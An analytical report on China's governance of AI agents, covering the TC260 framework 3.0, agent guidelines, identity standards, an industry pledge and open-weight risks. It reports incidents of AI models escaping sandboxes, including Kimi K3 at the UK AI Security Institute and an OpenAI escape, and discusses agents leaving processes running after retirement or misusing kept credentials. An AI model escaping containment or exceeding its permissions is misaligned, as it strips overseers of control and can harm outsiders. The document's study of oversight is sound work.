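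Version 3.0 of the framework retains the older, larger concern about losing control of AI. Its preface mentions signs that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. CNA reports that an expert interpretation of version 2.0, published on the regulator's website, referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose" that threatens human survival. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

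### Guidance for developers and operators

The framework has separate guidance for model developers, application developers, operators and users. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, explains that companies should build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. They should also have internal management rules and an emergency procedure so that they can find, trace and deal with problems.

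Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told the broadcaster that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would recheck a sample. He also wants the tests to change with the technology and continue throughout a product's life.

Rechecking a sample can deter carelessness because a company doesn't know whether the regulator will pick its system, but small samples miss many faults. If 10 of 100 systems have a serious fault, a regulator that inspects five at random has about a 58 per cent chance of finding none. Most of the assurance would therefore have to come from the companies and the third parties who check them.

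An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents, which OhmyNews compares to managing staff from hiring to retirement. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve its high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it must withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

The rule on retirement covers what remains after an agent is retired, which companies could easily forget. For example, if an agent has set up a program that sends payments every night, cancelling the agent's password may not stop the program. An auditor could check this by retiring a test agent, waiting a day and looking for anything it left behind.

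### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Four months before version 3.0, China's internet regulator, economic planner and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines meant to promote agents as well as control them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that they identify 19 uses for agents in areas such as science, industry and public services. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translates their formal name as "implementation opinions". The guidelines carry out part of the State Council's "AI+" policy of spreading AI through the economy.

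#### Detect, intervene, block and recover

According to CNA, developers should improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. If the bill-paying agent from the earlier example started sending money to an unknown supplier, the company's monitor could detect the first payment, and an employee could intervene by pausing the task. The payment system could block any further payments from the agent, and the company could recover by reclaiming the money and correcting its accounts.

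These are four separate abilities, and a company can be good at one and bad at another. OpenAI detected the September escape within 15 minutes but, if California's complaint is right, took two hours to intervene. Recovery also has limits. A bank may be able to return a payment, but nobody can make a competitor forget a trade secret that an agent has sent it, which is one more reason to require approval for irreversible actions.

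The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. This is less extreme than the scenario in the first framework. An agent that repeatedly deletes the wrong files could be out of control in this sense without trying to seize power.

#### The user's final decision

Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the authority to make the final decision. This is easy to arrange while the user still approves important steps, but difficult at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent may tell the user about a decision only after carrying it out.

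The right also belongs to the user, who may not be the person in danger. During a hacking test, the user is the developer, whose authority over the agent does not protect the owner of a server that the agent attacks. Protecting outsiders depends more on the duties to detect and block.

#### Legal consequences of a policy document

CNA describes these duties as requirements. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that the guidelines are a policy document, though it says they indicate where regulators are heading. But it also explains how a company with weak controls could be liable under existing laws on cybersecurity, personal data, contracts and consumer protection.

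In one of their examples, a customer service agent should only look up orders, but its permissions are so wide that it issues refunds. The company might be liable for failing to set reasonable limits. In another, an ordinary user persuades an agent that has kept an administrator's credentials to create an unauthorised account. If the company's logs can't show who authorised what, it may be at a disadvantage in a dispute. This gives a company a selfish reason to keep good records, even if nobody can fine it for ignoring the guidelines.

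### Standards, from optional to mandatory

Chinese documents on agents differ greatly in legal force. The following table lists the main ones, starting with the strongest.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National standard on agent safety | The state; drafting has begun | Mandatory once it takes effect |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Three government bodies | Policy, which regulators can pursue through other laws |
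| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | Not mandatory, but a benchmark for regulators |
| GB/Z 185-2026, May 2026 | The state's market regulator and standards administration | Recommended |
| T/SIA 065-2025, October 2025 | China Software Industry Association | An association's standard |

The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect the day it was published. Associations can issue standards quickly, which helps in a fast-moving field, but companies have less reason to follow an association's standard than one the state might enforce.

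#### GB/Z 185-2026

The GB/Z 185-2026 series consists of seven standards on how agents from different developers identify one another and work together. iXBT's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* reports that more than 70 organisations helped write them. Two of the standards cover how to register an agent, issue and check its credentials, and suspend, restore or revoke its identity. The other five cover the overall architecture and how agents find each other, exchange messages and call outside tools.

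Two agents should authenticate themselves before they interact, and what each may access should depend on its credentials and the result of that check. If a supplier's agent began sending false orders, the supplier's customers could identify the agent and refuse to deal with it. NIST's tenets on agent identity have similar aims.

The Mondaq lawyers describe two dangers that show the limits of this protection. An attacker might register a fake agent to intercept messages between real ones, which proper authentication should make much harder. Someone might also corrupt a medical database, so that a treatment agent changes a drug dose and a second agent passes the change on to many patients. Authentication would not stop this, because both agents' identities are genuine. The series could even help such errors spread by making agents easier to connect.

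An identity standard is also of limited use for containing agents, because an agent that has escaped from a test can use a stolen password or pretend to be a person. GB/Z 185-2026 mainly helps companies control agents that are working where they should be.

#### The mandatory standard

CNA reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Tse believes it would be the world's first such standard. Unlike the other documents, it could set a minimum that every company must meet, whether or not its rivals do.

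To be useful to an auditor, the standard would have to turn the general duties into tests. For example, testers could stage 300 forbidden actions of several kinds, and the company would pass only if its system blocked at least 297 of them before they took effect.

Meeting a standard is also limited evidence about a particular product. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, makes this point about robots and other AI-controlled machines. Chinese developers file certain models and algorithms with the authorities, but a filing may cover a different version, function or set of test conditions from those that apply to the finished machine. Likewise, complying with the national standards on training data doesn't prove that a model suits its job. A warehouse robot that passed its tests among tidy, well-lit shelves may perform much worse where people walk past and the light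 keeps changing.

### What companies have pledged

China's AI Industry Alliance issued safety commitments in December 2024. Twenty organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

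The convention has eight measures. Four of them are mainly about control:

- ways to verify agents and establish trust in them;
- stronger technical defences against flaws and attacks;
- better internal oversight and management;
- protection of users' data and rights.

The convention's other four points are mainly about growth: shared infrastructure, compatibility between different companies' systems, wider use in industry, and fair access to the technology. The convention is therefore as much a plan for the market as a safety agreement. Compatibility can help safety if it gives companies a common way to revoke an agent's access, but it doesn't keep an agent inside a test network.

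The companies promised to let industry associations and the public oversee how they develop agents. The eight measures do not include an outside audit or a board committee, both of which the American accord requires. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the state broadcaster that industry associations could share incident reports, collect case studies and help turn members' experience into standards. The public is less able to oversee the companies unless they publish information it can check.

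The "self-discipline" pledge also has government ties. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which led the group, belongs to the industry ministry, one of the three bodies behind the May guidelines. Companies may take the convention more seriously because CAICT answers to a ministry that regulates them.

#### Practice inside the companies

Yang Xiaofang, an Alibaba specialist in agent security, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports her view that companies now have to manage agents whose behaviour changes, instead of models with a fixed set of skills. She recommended analysing what agents do and building controls into every stage of a project. Her advice is sensible and gives some idea of Alibaba's thinking, but outsiders can learn little from it about how many of the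 company's agents have such controls or how often they fail.

CAICT writes in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage, that testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. It says industry urgently needs an overall plan of action. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) had proposed a cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, much like the one in ISO/IEC 42001, so companies already had a method.

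Han Kun's lawyers suggest that if tests reveal a serious problem, the company should fix it, restrict the product or keep the feature disabled. If the company accepts the remaining risk, it should record its reasons, who had the authority to approve the decision and how it will monitor the product afterwards. This control would be easy to audit because an inspector could ask for the record without knowing how the model works.

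### Open weights and the limits of control

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, inspect and change them, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. Publishing the weights limits which internal controls can work, because a developer's filters and monitors run on its own servers and don't cover copies that other people run elsewhere.

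A company can switch off a model that it keeps private. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts that in June 2026, after a US government directive, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all users for 18 days. No developer can do this with weights it has already released. Suppose people have downloaded 20,000 copies of an open model when somebody finds a dangerous flaw. Even if users replace 95 per cent of the copies with a corrected version, 1,000 unsafe copies remain, and anyone planning an attack would keep one.

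In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards in open models, and that developers can't update every copy. It is just as critical of closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust.

Open models also have advantages for security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to persuade a foreign company that its questions about hacking are legitimate.

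Whether publishing a model's weights helps defenders more than attackers depends on what the model can do. If it can only find well-known flaws, the benefit to defenders may well outweigh the help to attackers, who have other tools. The case for publishing is much weaker if the model can independently find and exploit new flaws in critical systems. Federico Fusco, a researcher whose paper Biometric Update summarises, argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence. He recommends that developers confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risk and give different users different levels of access. Developers cannot restrict access in this way if they publish the weights.

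For an open model, the most important control is the decision to release it, which the company cannot undo. Tests before release have to cover what the model can do after someone outside the company has removed its safeguards. After release, much of the responsibility passes to the businesses that use the model. Han Kun's lawyers advise these businesses to record exactly which version they have and its known limits, and to arrange to receive notice of updates and help after an incident. These measures work for users with a supplier contract, such as a hospital, but they don't stop criminals from misusing a downloaded copy.

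### What outsiders can check

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Chinese standards also provide for outside bodies and security researchers to test and audit open models, and allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments.

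Testing a model's weights doesn't reveal its developer's internal safety controls. A test can show that Kimi K3 can escape a sandbox, but not whether Moonshot's own test networks would have contained it, who would have received the alarm or whether that person could have stopped the run. If a company publishes no audits, outsiders have to rely on its own account, regulators' disclosures and incidents that become public. The American companies are also hard to examine from outside, but the July break-in at least led to a detailed technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR.

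Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for how well a model's safeguards work. The lack of safeguard tests is the most serious gap for internal control, because self-assessments are worth little without a dependable test to check them against.

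### Whether standards and state testing are enough

Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as a powerful technology whose risks the state can contain through technical standards, regulation and oversight. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry promised in September to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from "getting out of control". China has not proposed embedding independent evaluators in its companies, a measure Anthropic has proposed for the industry.

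The official position has the advantage that the state can set one minimum for the whole market, which the American companies can't easily do for their competitors. The state has also invested heavily in standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 78 cover common subjects such as data governance and security, while the other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. With this experience, the state can probably write a standard on containment, but its work on sectors like smart cities won't help it predict how hard a frontier model will try to escape.

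Distrust of American motives is also a factor. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress in September, an editorial in China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could help them stay ahead. But it isn't a reason to reject independent evaluators, because China could appoint them itself without involving any American company.

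Critics of relying on standards can point to the framework's very broad scope. It treats foreign export controls as a risk to AI security, and OhmyNews notes that it also covers ideological security, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. A regulator with few skilled testers could easily use most of their time on illegal content, which is easier to find than a weakness in a sandbox. Biometric Update makes the more general complaint that company-run safeguards lack consistency and independent oversight, which also applies in China as long as most of the standards are optional.

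China can hold back a product. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, and released several major products after the rules took effect that August. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the same regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. A model can do that long before its developer launches a product, so the regulator would need to know about companies' tests of unreleased models and have someone who could stop those tests.
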